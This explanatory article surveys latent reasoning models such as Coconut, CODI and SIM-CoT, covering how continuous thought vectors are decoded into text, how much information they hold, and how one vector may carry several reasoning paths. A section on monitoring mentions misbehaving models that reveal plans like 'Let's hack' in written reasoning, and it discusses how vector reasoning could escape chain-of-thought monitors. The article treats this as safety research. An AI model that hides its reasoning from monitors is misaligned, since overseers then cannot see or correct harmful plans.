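# What continuous thought vectors carry beyond their decoded text

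## Continuous thoughts, their decoded text and the argument about what is left out

A latent reasoning model is a language model that does some or all of its intermediate reasoning in vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of words. Each of these vectors is called a continuous thought. The model uses it as its next input, where an ordinary language model would use the word it had just produced. People cannot read these vectors directly, so researchers have built tools that turn them into words. Some latent reasoning models come with an auxiliary decoder, a second network that learns to write out one reasoning step from each continuous thought. The words it produces are the decoded text.

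The argument against treating the decoded text as a transcript of the model's reasoning is that the text may leave some of that reasoning out. A vector has room for more than one short step. The model may use that room, for instance to keep track of several ways of solving the problem, and the decoder's training does not require the text to include them.

### How written reasoning passes through words

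Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table gives each token a vector, called its embedding. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass the embeddings of the text so far through a stack of layers. At every position, each layer computes a new vector, called a hidden state, using information from earlier positions. Much of the research covered here uses GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model whose hidden states each have 768 numbers.

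The output layer takes *h*, the last layer's hidden state at the final position, and multiplies it by a matrix *W* that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities, softmax(*Wh*). The model picks one token from that distribution, appends its embedding to the input and runs again.

Frontier models have around 100 layers, according to an estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, and a hard problem may need more consecutive steps than one run through those layers allows. Chain-of-thought reasoning gets around this limit by having the model write an intermediate result as text, which becomes input for the next run. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down one's working on a scratchpad.

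*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) uses the following problem as an illustration. Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 minutes for a sudoku. How long does she spend solving 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus? The training-style solution has three steps: 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. The first two steps could be done in either order.

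A model that reasons in writing has to choose one token at each step. Suppose that at the first result its output layer gives "30" a probability of 0.6 and "40" a probability of 0.3. If the model picks "30", the embedding of "30" enters the next run, and that embedding is the same whatever the runner-up was. Later positions can still attend to hidden states from earlier ones, so the rest of the computation is not lost, but this information can only move across positions or up through the layers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the written token is the only route by which information gets from later layers back down to earlier ones.

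### Coconut: feeding the hidden state back

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a second method, Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". During reasoning, the model skips the output layer and the lookup table and uses *h* directly as its next input. A special marker after the question switches the model into this latent mode. The hidden state at the marker becomes the first continuous thought. The model then runs again with that vector at the end of its input, the new final hidden state becomes the second thought, and so on. A second marker switches the model back to ordinary text for the answer. The main experiments fix the number of thoughts at six.

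A pretrained model has never seen its own hidden states as input, so it has to learn what to do with them. Hao and colleagues start from written solutions and remove them in stages. For Carmen's problem the stages look like this:

- At the start, the model trains on the question, all three written steps and the answer.
- In the first stage, continuous thoughts take the place of "10 × 3 = 30". The other two steps and the answer stay in writing.
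- In the second stage, "5 × 8 = 40" goes as well, and more thoughts take its place.
- By the end no written step remains. The model goes from the question through its thoughts to "70".

For arithmetic, two continuous thoughts replace each written step. This happens over three stages, and a fourth removes any written steps left in longer solutions without adding more thoughts.

The training loss covers only the text that comes after the thoughts. Hao and colleagues state that this objective encourages a thought to help predict that text, not to compress the step it replaced. In the first stage above, the text begins with "5 × 8 = 40". A thought that already carried the 40 would help predict this line, one that carried the 30 would help with the next line, and one that carried both would help most. The loss does not determine which of these a thought carries.

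GPT-2 trained in these stages solves 34.1% of test problems in GSM8k, a collection of grade-school word problems. Without the staged removal, Coconut's score drops to 14.4%. A version that answers immediately solves 16.5%, and one that reasons in writing solves 42.9%. On a logic task that requires planning, Coconut does better than written reasoning, with 97.0% against 77.5%.

### CODI: distilling written reasoning into vectors

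*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same loop of hidden states but adds a small two-layer network that adjusts each thought before it re-enters the model. It replaces the stages with a single round of training in which one model learns two tasks, both starting from the question. In the teacher task, the model learns to write the reasoning and the answer. In the student task, it produces six continuous thoughts and then gives the answer.

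A third loss trains the student's hidden states to match the teacher's at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:". By that point the teacher's hidden states contain information from the written steps. The loss measures the absolute difference between the two sets of hidden states in every layer. Without this loss, GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8k falls from 43.7% to 24.5%. With it, CODI almost matches the 44.1% that GPT-2 reaches with written reasoning. On the larger Llama-3.2-1B, CODI reaches 55.6%, compared with 61.6% for written reasoning.

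Shen and colleagues also delete the last step of each written solution, because the teacher could otherwise copy that step's result and ignore the earlier steps. For Carmen's problem, the solution would still include the 30 and the 40 but not their sum. Leaving the last step in lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points.

CODI's training constrains what each thought contains even less than Coconut's does. No term in the loss links the second thought to the second step, for example. The six vectors can divide the work in any way that produces the target hidden states at the colon and the correct answer.

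### The two test beds

Most of the evidence comes from two datasets, and both are small, artificial worlds.

GSM8k-Aug is an enlarged version of GSM8k, with about 385,000 training problems generated with GPT-4. In the version that most latent reasoning work uses, the solutions contain only equations, as in Carmen's case. Each problem comes with one such solution, called its annotated path, but usually has other valid solutions too. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe added alternatives from a companion dataset, they had between one and ten valid solutions per problem, with a median of five. This is an undercount, because the companion dataset keeps the number of steps fixed and so leaves out solutions that merge two steps into one.

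ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues built for the Coconut work, tests route-finding instead of arithmetic. Each question lists a few dozen statements about invented categories and asks which of two categories someone belongs to. In one example, which asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus, the annotated path is that Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, and every brimpus is a lempus. Other statements lead to dead ends, one at dumpus, which Tom also is, and another that runs from terpus through fompus to yerpus. There is also a longer route to the answer, because every terpus is a gerpus and every gerpus is a brimpus. Drawn as a graph, an average question has 23 nodes and 36 links, and the shortest route to the answer takes 3.8 steps.

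In Carmen's problem, the solution needs both the 30 and the 40, and their order is arbitrary, so a model can compute them together. In ProsQA, the branches compete and most are wrong. A vector that held several of them would represent a search still in progress, which would be a stronger finding than two needed values computed together.

### Three ways to read a vector

The *logit lens* applies the model's output layer to a continuous thought, as if the model were about to produce a word, and lists the most likely tokens. It needs no training, but it can show only what fits in a single token, and it misses anything the vector stores in directions that do not align with the vocabulary.

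Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the lens to a Coconut-trained GPT-2 working on Carmen's problem. The top ten tokens for the first vector include 3 and 10, and 30 ranks first for the second. The top ten for the fourth include 5 and 8, while 40 ranks first for the fifth and 70 for the last. These numbers follow the annotated path in order. The top ten for the second vector also include 20 and 300, which belong to no step of that path, and the lens alone cannot show whether they are noise.

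A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen label from a hidden state. A researcher could collect thoughts from many problems like Carmen's and train a probe to predict the sudoku total from the second thought. If the probe succeeded on new problems, the total would be recoverable from that vector, regardless of what the logit lens listed. However, a probe only tests for information that someone has already thought to look for.

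An *auxiliary decoder* writes a whole reasoning step from one continuous thought. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an add-on for Coconut, CODI and similar methods, trains a second language model of the same design as the reasoning model to do this. The decoder receives only that thought, without the question or the other thoughts, and learns to produce the matching step of the annotated path. For the first thought in Carmen's problem, the target is "10 × 3 = 30". The two models train together, so the decoder's errors also reshape the thoughts. This was the main purpose, because Coconut's training tends to collapse as the number of thoughts grows. Supervising each step makes training more stable and raises GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8k from 36.6% to 44.8%. After training, the reasoning model runs without the decoder.

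Wei and colleagues also present the decoder as a way to interpret thoughts, by turning each one into a readable summary for checking and for diagnosing errors. Shen and colleagues make a stronger claim about CODI. They read its thoughts with the model's own output layer and write that decoding makes the reasoning process transparent.

### The argument

The case against reading decoded text as a transcript has four premises.

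1. A continuous thought can hold more than the text of one reasoning step.
2. Trained models put other content there, above all other candidate reasoning paths.
3. That content affects the answer.
4. A decoder trained on the text of one path does not report it.

Therefore the decoded text neither reveals nor limits what the vector holds.

In Carmen's problem, the worry is that the first thought contains both the 30 and the 40 and the model uses both to get 70, but the decoder prints only "10 × 3 = 30".

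The first premise, about capacity, looks easy to meet because a vector has hundreds of numbers and its decoded text has only a handful of tokens, but usable capacity is harder to determine than raw capacity. The second concerns what training produces. Hao and colleagues reported signs of parallel search in Coconut, but later work disputes their interpretation. The third needs separate proof, because a vector can contain extractable information that the model never uses. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) makes this point by showing that patterns others had credited to latent reasoning also appear in comparison models without the supposed mechanism. The fourth depends on what the decoder's training rewards.

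The two halves of the conclusion also rely on different premises. The claim that the text fails to *reveal* something requires the second premise, because there must be something to reveal. The claim that the text sets no *limit* requires only that the vector has room for more and that the decoder would print the same step whether or not that room was used. The decoded text then cannot rule out extra content, even in a model that has none. Someone could therefore reject the second premise for every model trained so far and still have no grounds for trusting the decoded text as a complete account. The third premise determines how much this matters, since extra content that never affects the answer is of little concern.

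When a model writes "30" in its reasoning, that token is input to its next run. The written text is therefore part of the computation, though it may still be incomplete or misleading about why the model answers as it does. With continuous thoughts, the next run takes the vector as input and doesn't use the text decoded from it, which is why Wei and colleagues can remove the decoder without changing any answers.

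### Why it matters for monitoring

AI safety researchers can look in a model's written reasoning for harmful plans before the model acts on them. Korbak and colleagues note that misbehaving models have often revealed their intentions there with phrases such as "Let's hack". On hard enough tasks, a transformer has to use the text as working memory, so some of the relevant reasoning must appear there, though not necessarily the part that reveals a harmful plan. Korbak and colleagues warn that models that reason in continuous vectors might not need to express any of their reasoning in text.

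In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model on a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. According to Hashim, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that if true this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tests whether a monitor can use decoded text to tell when a hint has changed a model's answer. The hint was the correct answer, placed in the prompt as a user's guess. For SIM-CoT, a classifier that read the decoder's text did no better than one that saw only the final answer. Probes on the model's activations did best in most settings, but most of them read the answer token, so their success is little evidence about the thoughts. When the researchers limited the comparison to the reasoning itself,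 on arithmetic, a probe on the continuous thoughts also beat a classifier that read the logit lens's output. The models were small, and the researchers had trained them to rely on hints. Even so, the vectors held usable information about what had swayed the answer, and a monitor reading the text picked up less of it.

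## How much a vector can hold, and what counts as surplus

A hidden state in GPT-2 small consists of 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits per number. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so one token conveys at most log₂ 50,257, or about 15.6 bits. A single continuous thought could therefore hold as much information as about 787 tokens, far more than the argument's first premise requires. However, a thought usually stands for more than one token, and a model may be able to use only a small part of those 12,288 bits.

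### The bandwidth argument

*AI 2027*, a scenario of AI development first published in April 2025, gives a clear version of the argument from raw size. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a model that reasons in "neuralese", the scenario's term for vectors that a model passes back to its own early layers. An explanatory note estimates how much written tokens limit the information that later layers can send back to earlier ones. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 contains 16.6 bits, about the size of one 16-bit number, while the vector that passes from layer to layer contains thousands of such numbers. Feeding that vector back could therefore transmit "over 1,000 times more information". *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) makes the same comparison, with about 15 bits per token against 40,960 bits for a hidden state of 2,560 numbers, a difference of roughly 2,700 times.

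According to the essay *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a model that reasons in writing loses information twice, first when the output layer reduces the hidden state to token probabilities and again when sampling keeps just one token. The essay also considers the reply that the vocabulary may divide the vector space into exactly the distinctions that matter, which would make the lost information superfluous. It treats this as doubtful because it would be strange if machines that can use rich vectors did best with tokens that represent human speech sounds.

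That is only a plausibility argument, and the performance of latent reasoning models gives it mixed support. If models could exploit a thousandfold advantage in bandwidth, they ought to be more accurate. Coconut beats written reasoning on route-finding but trails it on grade-school maths. *Reflections on Neuralese*, an essay that applies the bit count to Coconut on GPT-2, concedes that there are many reasons to expect the theoretical ratio not to hold in practice. It does not list them, to avoid helping anyone build more capable models.

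### Correcting the comparison

Coconut uses two thoughts for each written step in arithmetic, so it is fairer to compare the vectors for a whole step with the text of that step. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) give the upper limits for both in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*. A written step of *n* tokens can hold at most *n* × log₂(vocabulary size) bits. A latent step of *g* vectors with *d* numbers each can hold at most *g* × *d* × *b* bits, where *b* is how many bits of each number are reliable despite rounding and noise. For a step of eight tokens, the text limit is 8 × 15.6, or about 125 bits. The raw count for one vector is 98 times that limit, compared with 787 times the limit for a single token.

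Real steps convey far less than 125 bits, because grammar and arithmetic fix most of the text. Carmen's question contains four numbers. If the first step combines two of them with one of the four basic operations, there are at most 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 possibilities, and each choice determines the result. So someone who has the question learns less than 6 bits from "10 × 3 = 30". This makes the premise easier to satisfy, because one step takes up very little of a vector's capacity and leaves room for others.

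The doubtful part of the raw count is the 16 bits per number. It assumes that every pattern of bits is a distinct message, so that a change in the last digit of one coordinate makes a difference that some reader can pick up. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, give a formula that drops this assumption. They compress web-search results into a few vectors for an AI agent to read, and they put the capacity of *m* such vectors at

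*C* = *m* × *d*ₑ × log₂ *k*,

where *d*ₑ is the number of coordinates that effectively vary and *k* is the number of values a reader can tell apart in each. With all 768 coordinates and 65,536 values, one vector gets the full 12,288 bits. With 100 effective coordinates and four values each, it gets 200. The formula still assumes that every combination of values can occur, and in trained networks coordinates often vary together, which rules many combinations out. Several paths in the same vector can also interfere with one another, and researchers can reduce *k* on purpose by adding noise. Liu and colleagues add that the information usable in practice depends on how well one network writes the vector and how well another reads it.

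Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 on GSM8k-Aug with an auxiliary decoder. The model reached 34.9% accuracy with one vector per step, 39.1% with two, and 43.1% with written reasoning. They conclude that squeezing a step into too few vectors creates a bottleneck. If the model could freely use thousands of bits per vector, any arithmetic step would fit in one. However, a second vector also gives the model another run through its layers, so some or all of the gain may come from extra computation.

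### Packing text into one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues measured how much text a language model can read out of a single vector. They froze an existing model's weights and put a separate adjustable vector in front of each text. They then adjusted each vector by gradient descent, for up to 5,000 steps, to make the model predict its text. They counted a text length as successful if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly, given the correct tokens before each one.

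They also measured what the vector itself contributed, because a language model can guess much of an ordinary book without help. This *information gain* is how much the vector reduces the model's total surprise at the text, in bits. The table gives results for passages from books, and its last column divides the gain by the raw 16-bit count.

| Model | Numbers in the vector | Longest text recovered (tokens) | Information gain (bits) | Share of raw count |
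|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 396 | 3.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 793 | 2.4% |
| OLMo-1B | 2,048 | 384 | 1,901 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 2,120 | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 4,866 | 7.4% |

Larger models generally recover more from a vector, but model size and vector width do not fully explain the differences. OLMo-1B and Pythia-1.4B have vectors of the same width and vocabularies of the same size, yet OLMo-1B recovers more than twice as many bits. Pythia-2.8B does slightly worse than Pythia-1.4B. Kuratov and colleagues suspect that training quality matters.

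A vector's capacity is limited by a text's total surprise (how unpredictable the text is to the model, measured in bits) rather than by its length. Each model recovers a text almost perfectly if this total is below a threshold specific to that model. Above the threshold, the vector removes a roughly constant number of bits of surprise, and the rest of the text stays uncertain. With unpredictable random words, Llama-3.1-8B recovers only 792 tokens instead of 1,568, but the gain in bits is about the same. Predictable text uses little of this capacity, and equations are highly predictable to a model trained on them.

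Pythia-160M is the closest match to GPT-2 small, with vectors of the same width. It recovers about 400 bits from one vector on book passages and about 500 on random words. Even if each written step takes the maximum of 125 bits, one vector can hold three or four steps. The premise therefore holds, but by a much smaller margin than the raw count suggests. A model trained to read such vectors might recover more than these frozen models do.

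These results concern only how much text a model can read from a vector. An optimiser produced the vectors by working on one text at a time, for up to 20 minutes in the largest cases, whereas a latent reasoning model has to produce its next thought in one run through its layers. Kuratov and colleagues note that trained encoders, which also produce their vectors directly, typically compress text without loss by a factor of ten at most. Ten tokens per vector is enough for one or two equations. When Kuratov and colleagues compressed the same 64-token text several times from different starting points, the resulting vectors were often no more alike than vectors for different texts, and blends of two working vectors produced errors. Nothing suggests that ordinary training would lead a model to write such vectors, or that a model could calculate with them instead of just reproducing the text they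 contain.

A network can learn to write compact vectors if it doesn't have to preserve everything. Liu and colleagues trained their compressor only to preserve the agent's next action. Agents that read its vectors used 70% to 89% fewer tokens and answered more questions correctly than agents that read the full search results. Coconut's training similarly rewards thoughts for helping with the text that follows. A latent reasoning model may therefore be limited more by what its training rewards it for storing than by how much its vectors can hold.

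### Why a thought adds no Shannon information

Capacity describes the set of all possible vectors. For a particular thought, Claude Shannon's standard theory, which measures information as a reduction in uncertainty, surprisingly implies that the thought adds no information to the question and the model's weights. Coconut and CODI sample nothing while they reason in vectors, so the question and the weights determine every number in every thought, apart from rounding effects in the hardware. Someone with both and unlimited computing power could work out the thought, so seeing it would not reduce their uncertainty about anything. In symbols, if *Q* is the question, *Z* the thought and *Y* anything one might want to know, the information that *Z* gives about *Y* once *Q* is known is *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *Q*) = 0.

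Written reasoning also adds no information beyond the question if the model always picks the most likely token; only random sampling does. The bandwidth figures have little to do with content, as a related calculation shows. Identifying one of the 385,000 training problems in GSM8k-Aug takes log₂ 385,000, or 18.6 bits, and that choice determines everything the model computes about the problem. By this measure, the thoughts for the whole dataset differ by little more than one token's worth of information.

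Researchers who use probes to study language models ran into the same difficulty. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that a model's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property, such as a word's part of speech, as the sentence itself. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot increase the information it contains about something else. The paper concludes that probing may not be well founded and that the field needs a definition of how *easy* information is to extract.

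In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) accept the theorem but reject the conclusion. An encrypted document and its decrypted version contain the same information about the document's topic, but everyone would rather have the decrypted one because the work of decryption is already done. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) treat this as a general paradox. By classical measures of information, mathematicians learn nothing when they derive theorems from axioms, and AlphaZero learned almost nothing in becoming superhuman at games, since it started from simple rules. The paradox disappears if the definition of information accounts for how much computation the observer can do.

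A continuous thought adds the results of work already done. The question about Carmen implies that the sudokus take 40 minutes, but getting that number requires multiplying 5 by 8. If a vector already contains the 40, whatever reads it can skip the multiplication.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this idea into a measure. They start by fixing a class of readers *V*. A reader is a function that takes an input *x* and gives a probability to each possible value of *Y*. *V* might contain all linear classifiers, for example, or all networks of a certain size. The uncertainty that remains after seeing *X* is the average surprise of the best reader in the class:

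*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = the smallest average of −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*) over all readers *f* in *V*.

*H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the same quantity when the readers see no input. The usable information from *X* about *Y* is the difference:

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*).

Usable information equals Shannon's measure if *V* contains every possible function. If *V* is smaller, the data-processing inequality no longer applies and computation can create usable information. For example, decrypting a message lets ordinary text classifiers identify its topic, which they could not do from the encrypted version. Usable information is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require that readers be able to ignore the input. For readers that make linear predictions with errors of a fixed size, it is a multiple of the fraction of variance explained, a standard score for how well one set of numbers predicts another.

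Estimating the measure requires training only two models, one that is given the input and one that is not, according to *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021). Because the training data are finite, the estimate can be too high or too low.

Chen and colleagues do something close to this for latent reasoning. They freeze several trained models, train a decoder of fixed design to recover each written step from the thoughts, and use its loss to measure how much information the thoughts contain. They acknowledge that a limited decoder may underestimate this. However, their *Y* is the annotated step, so they measure what a thought has in common with the text, and a second path in the same vector would not improve the score.

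### A definition of surplus content

To measure what a thought contains *beyond* its text, the comparison has to start from a reader who already has the text. Hewitt and colleagues worked out the necessary extension for probes in general. They train one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline together with the vector, and take the difference in performance. Applied to decoded text, this gives a working definition of surplus content. Let *D* be the decoded text, *Q* the question and *Z* the thought. The surplus about some fact *Y*, for a class of readers *V*, is

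*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *Q*, *D*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *Q*, *D*, *Z*).

Scoring the vector and the text separately and then subtracting gives wrong answers. Suppose a thought vector contains only the number 40, its text contains only the number 30, and *Y* is their total. Readers who see just one of the two are about equally uncertain about *Y*, so subtraction would put the vector's advantage near zero. But a reader with both can add them and get 70. The two methods also give different results on real models. Hewitt and colleagues compared each layer of ELMo, an older language model, with the plain word vectors at its input. By subtraction, the top layer had 0.16 bits more information about parts of speech, but by their conditional method it contributed 0.20 bits.

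The amount of surplus depends heavily on the readers, so a figure for it means little without a description of them. Suppose that in a set of problems built like Carmen's, the sudoku total has 16 equally likely values, or 4 bits of uncertainty, and the decoded text gives only the crossword total. Linear readers might roughly estimate the sudoku total from the numbers in the question, leaving 2.5 bits of uncertainty. If adding the thought vector reduces that to 1 bit, the surplus is 1.5 bits. Readers that can multiply can work out the sudoku total from the question alone, so for them the surplus is zero. Stronger readers can also find more surplus than weaker ones, if the vector stores something in a form that only they can decipher.

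We can check the definition against several kinds of content, one of which is information copied from the question. The first thought in Carmen's problem may well contain the 5 and the 8, which "10 × 3 = 30" leaves out. The definition includes *Q* because, if the baseline were the decoded text alone, these numbers would count as surplus even though anyone monitoring the model can look them up.

An answer that the model works out early is harder to classify. Suppose a simple probe can read 70 from the first thought, while the text suggests that the model has only got as far as the crosswords. The answer is surplus for linear readers but not for a reader that can solve the problem, even though knowing that the model has already finished would be useful to a monitor. The remedy is to make *Y* the answer the model is *going to give*, which is about the model rather than the problem. If the model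 is about to answer 75 by mistake, skill at arithmetic does not help a reader predict 75 from the question. The reader needs the thought to predict it, unless they run the model. Problems that a model gets wrong are therefore especially informative.

Numerical noise poses the opposite problem. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order on each run and round them differently, so the last digits of a thought can change. In Shannon's sense these digits are the only new information in the vector, because the question and the weights do not fix them. They don't help anyone predict anything about the problem or the model's answer, so they contribute no surplus for any *Y* of interest. But digits that look like noise to one class of readers may have content for another. Finzi and colleagues point out that no efficient observer without the key can distinguish the output of a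 good pseudorandom number generator from real randomness.

The last case is a second valid path, where the meaning of a positive result depends on the choice of *Y*. If a probe finds 40 in the first thought, the model might be computing the solution that starts with the sudokus, or it might be one step ahead on the annotated path, which also needs the 40. A number that belongs only to another method is a better target. For example, Carmen could pair each of the 3 crosswords with a sudoku, at 15 minutes a pair, which gives 45, and then add 25 minutes for the other 5 sudokus. No step of the annotated path produces 45, so finding it in a thought would be much better evidence of a second path. That result would still have to be compared with readers of the question, because a probe may compute part of the 45 from the original numbers by itself.

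### Stored, readable, read by the model, and effective

Usable information is what an outside reader could learn from a vector. It differs from what the vector stores in principle and from what the model does with it. Attempts to recover a prompt from hidden states show how large the gap can be between what a vector stores and what a reader can extract.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in standard transformers, two different prompts almost never lead to the same hidden state at the last token. Because every component of the network is smooth in a strong sense, the distance between the two hidden states is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights so thin that random initialization has probability zero of landing in it. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts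 different hidden states, and they show that gradient descent does not move the weights into that set. In about 5 billion comparisons between real prompts, they found no two hidden states that were the same.

Coconut's first thought is a hidden state of this kind, so in principle it identifies the entire question. The theorem as stated does not cover later thoughts, because the model computes them from vectors as well as tokens. It also assumes unlimited numerical precision. GPT-2 accepts prompts of up to 1,024 tokens, and there are about 2^15,992 prompts of that length. A vector of 768 16-bit numbers has only 2^12,288 possible patterns, so some prompts must share a vector, although nearly all prompts of that length are gibberish.

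A proof that the hidden states contain the prompt does not provide a way to recover it. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SIPIT, that tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the observed hidden state, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. On 20-token prompts to GPT-2 small, it recovered every token, in 28 seconds on average. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, searched through continuous vectors and chose a token only at the end. They recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with a longer and wider search that took about 27 seconds per token. Most errors involved common function words, while content words were recovered almost perfectly.

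Both methods need the model's weights and the hidden states at *every* position. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the final vector alone as an open problem. *Rep2Text* (2025) trains a language model to reconstruct a text from one hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B, and its results show how much harder this is. On a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1, the reconstructions score about 0.60 for 8-token texts and 0.36 for 64-token texts. They preserve the general topic much better than the wording. A single vector may identify a text uniquely even though current decoders recover only its gist, so failing to read something from a thought is poor evidence that the thought does not contain it.

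The model may use more or less of the information in a vector than an outside probe can recover. In one sense the Cramming experiment measured the model's own use, because the frozen model itself had to get the text out of the vector. For vectors that a model produces as it works, *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) uses Fisher information, which measures how fast the model's next-token probabilities change as the hidden state moves in a given direction. A small movement changes the prediction a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, so a probe could find 40 along a direction that has little effect on the prediction. The paper treats how these directions relate to the ones from which an outsider can recover the input as a separate question from whether the input leaks at all.

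For a continuous thought, the prediction that matters most is the final answer, several runs later. Removing content from the thought may leave that answer unchanged even if the model normally uses that content. Suppose the first thought contains the 40 and later runs normally use it. If a researcher removes it, those runs can still attend to the 5 and the 8 in the question and multiply them again, and the model answers 70 as before. The unchanged answer shows that the model could do without the stored 40 in that case, but not that the 40 normally goes unused.

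## How one vector can represent several reasoning paths

Room for several steps in a vector does not explain how a model could keep them apart, or carry them all forward in one run through its layers. The main theoretical answer treats a thought as a weighted sum. Suppose that every intermediate state a line of reasoning can reach, such as "Tom is a brimpus", has its own direction **u** in the vector space. A thought *z* is a superposition of paths if it is approximately

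*z* = λ₁**u**₁ + λ₂**u**₂ + … + λₖ**u**ₖ,

where at least two of the weights λ are clearly above zero and their states lie on different candidate paths. For this to amount to parallel search, the next run must also continue from each of those states, not just from the one with the largest weight.

### Three things it is easily confused with

A next-token distribution that gives both "30" and "40" a sizeable probability, as in Carmen's problem, reflects uncertainty about what to write, but it isn't evidence that later computation will follow both options.

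Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning*, describe a method, CoT2, in which the two ideas nearly coincide. Each CoT2 thought is the average of all token embeddings, weighted by the model's own next-token probabilities. Such a mixture carries several paths forward if the model treats each ingredient separately:

P(next | α₁**e**₁ + α₂**e**₂) = α₁ P(next | **e**₁) + α₂ P(next | **e**₂).

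If this holds at every step, a single CoT2 run gives exactly the answer distribution that written reasoning would give on average over many sampled solutions. This is faster than sampling, which needs on the order of 1/ε² written solutions to estimate that distribution to within an error ε. However, the equation is an assumption about the model that a transformer's design does not guarantee.

Interpretability researchers use "superposition" in a different sense, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines as a layer of *n* dimensions representing many more than *n* features. A vector can have this kind of superposition without representing several paths, and vice versa. For example, a hidden state might encode that the text is English, that it is a question and that it concerns Tom. These features all apply at once, whereas the states in a superposition of paths are alternatives or separate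 branches of work.

Several likely tokens may also be different wordings of the same step. After "10 × 3", a model could give similar probabilities to "=" and "is", or to "30" and "thirty", and the solution would continue the same way in each case. Alternatives count as different reasoning paths only if they lead to different later steps.

### A network that searches a graph in parallel

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) works out the weighted-sum idea in full for the problem underlying ProsQA. The problem is to find which of two target nodes in a directed graph can be reached from a start node. Each node is a single token, and each link is three tokens: its source, its target and an end marker.

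Zhu and colleagues chose the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand. In their construction the node embeddings are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and any two have a dot product of zero. The dot product of a thought with a node's embedding is therefore that node's weight in the sum. If *V*꜀ is the set of nodes reachable within *c* links, the *c*-th thought is

**t**꜀ = (1/√|*V*꜀|) × (the sum of **u**ᵥ over all nodes *v* in *V*꜀).

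The factor in front keeps the length of the vector at 1. One run turns this thought into the next one as follows:

1. The first layer copies the source and target of each link into separate parts of the vector at that link's marker.
2. In the second layer, attention compares the thought with every stored source. The dot product is positive if the source is in the sum and zero if it is not, so nearly all the attention goes, in equal shares, to links that leave a node already reached.
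3. Attention adds the targets of those links to the thought.
4. A filter removes every node whose weight is below 1/(4*n*), where *n* is the number of nodes in the graph, and gives all the others equal weight. Normalisation then brings the length back to 1.

To get the answer, the model runs once more on an answer marker. The first layer copies the last thought to the marker's position, and the second layer adds the two candidate targets. The reachable target now appears twice, once from the search and once as a candidate, and everything else appears at most once.

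### A small graph by hand

Suppose a graph has a start node S, its children A and B, and its grandchildren C, D and E. The links are S→A, S→B, A→C, A→D, B→D and B→E. Another node, X, links to C, but no node links to X. The question is whether E or X is reachable from S.

The search begins with the embedding of S. Two links leave S, one to A and one to B, so each gets half the attention and adds its target's embedding with a weight of 1/(2√3), or 0.289. The √3 comes from the link markers, which each store three unit vectors scaled to a total length of 1. With seven nodes, the filter's cutoff is 1/28, or 0.036, so A and B both pass, and the first thought is (**u**ₛ + **u**ₐ + **u**_B)/√3.

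Six links leave these three nodes, and each adds its target with a weight of 1/(6√3), or about 0.096. D receives this weight twice because both A and B link to it. The link X→C adds nothing because X is not in the sum. The filter then evens out the weights.

| Node | Start | Thought 1 | Second run, before the filter | Thought 2 | Score in the answer run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.408 | 0.302 |
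| A | 0 | 0.577 | 0.674 | 0.408 | 0.302 |
| B | 0 | 0.577 | 0.674 | 0.408 | 0.302 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0.408 | 0.302 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.408 | 0.302 |
| **E** (target) | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0.408 | **0.603** |
| **X** (target) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0.302** |

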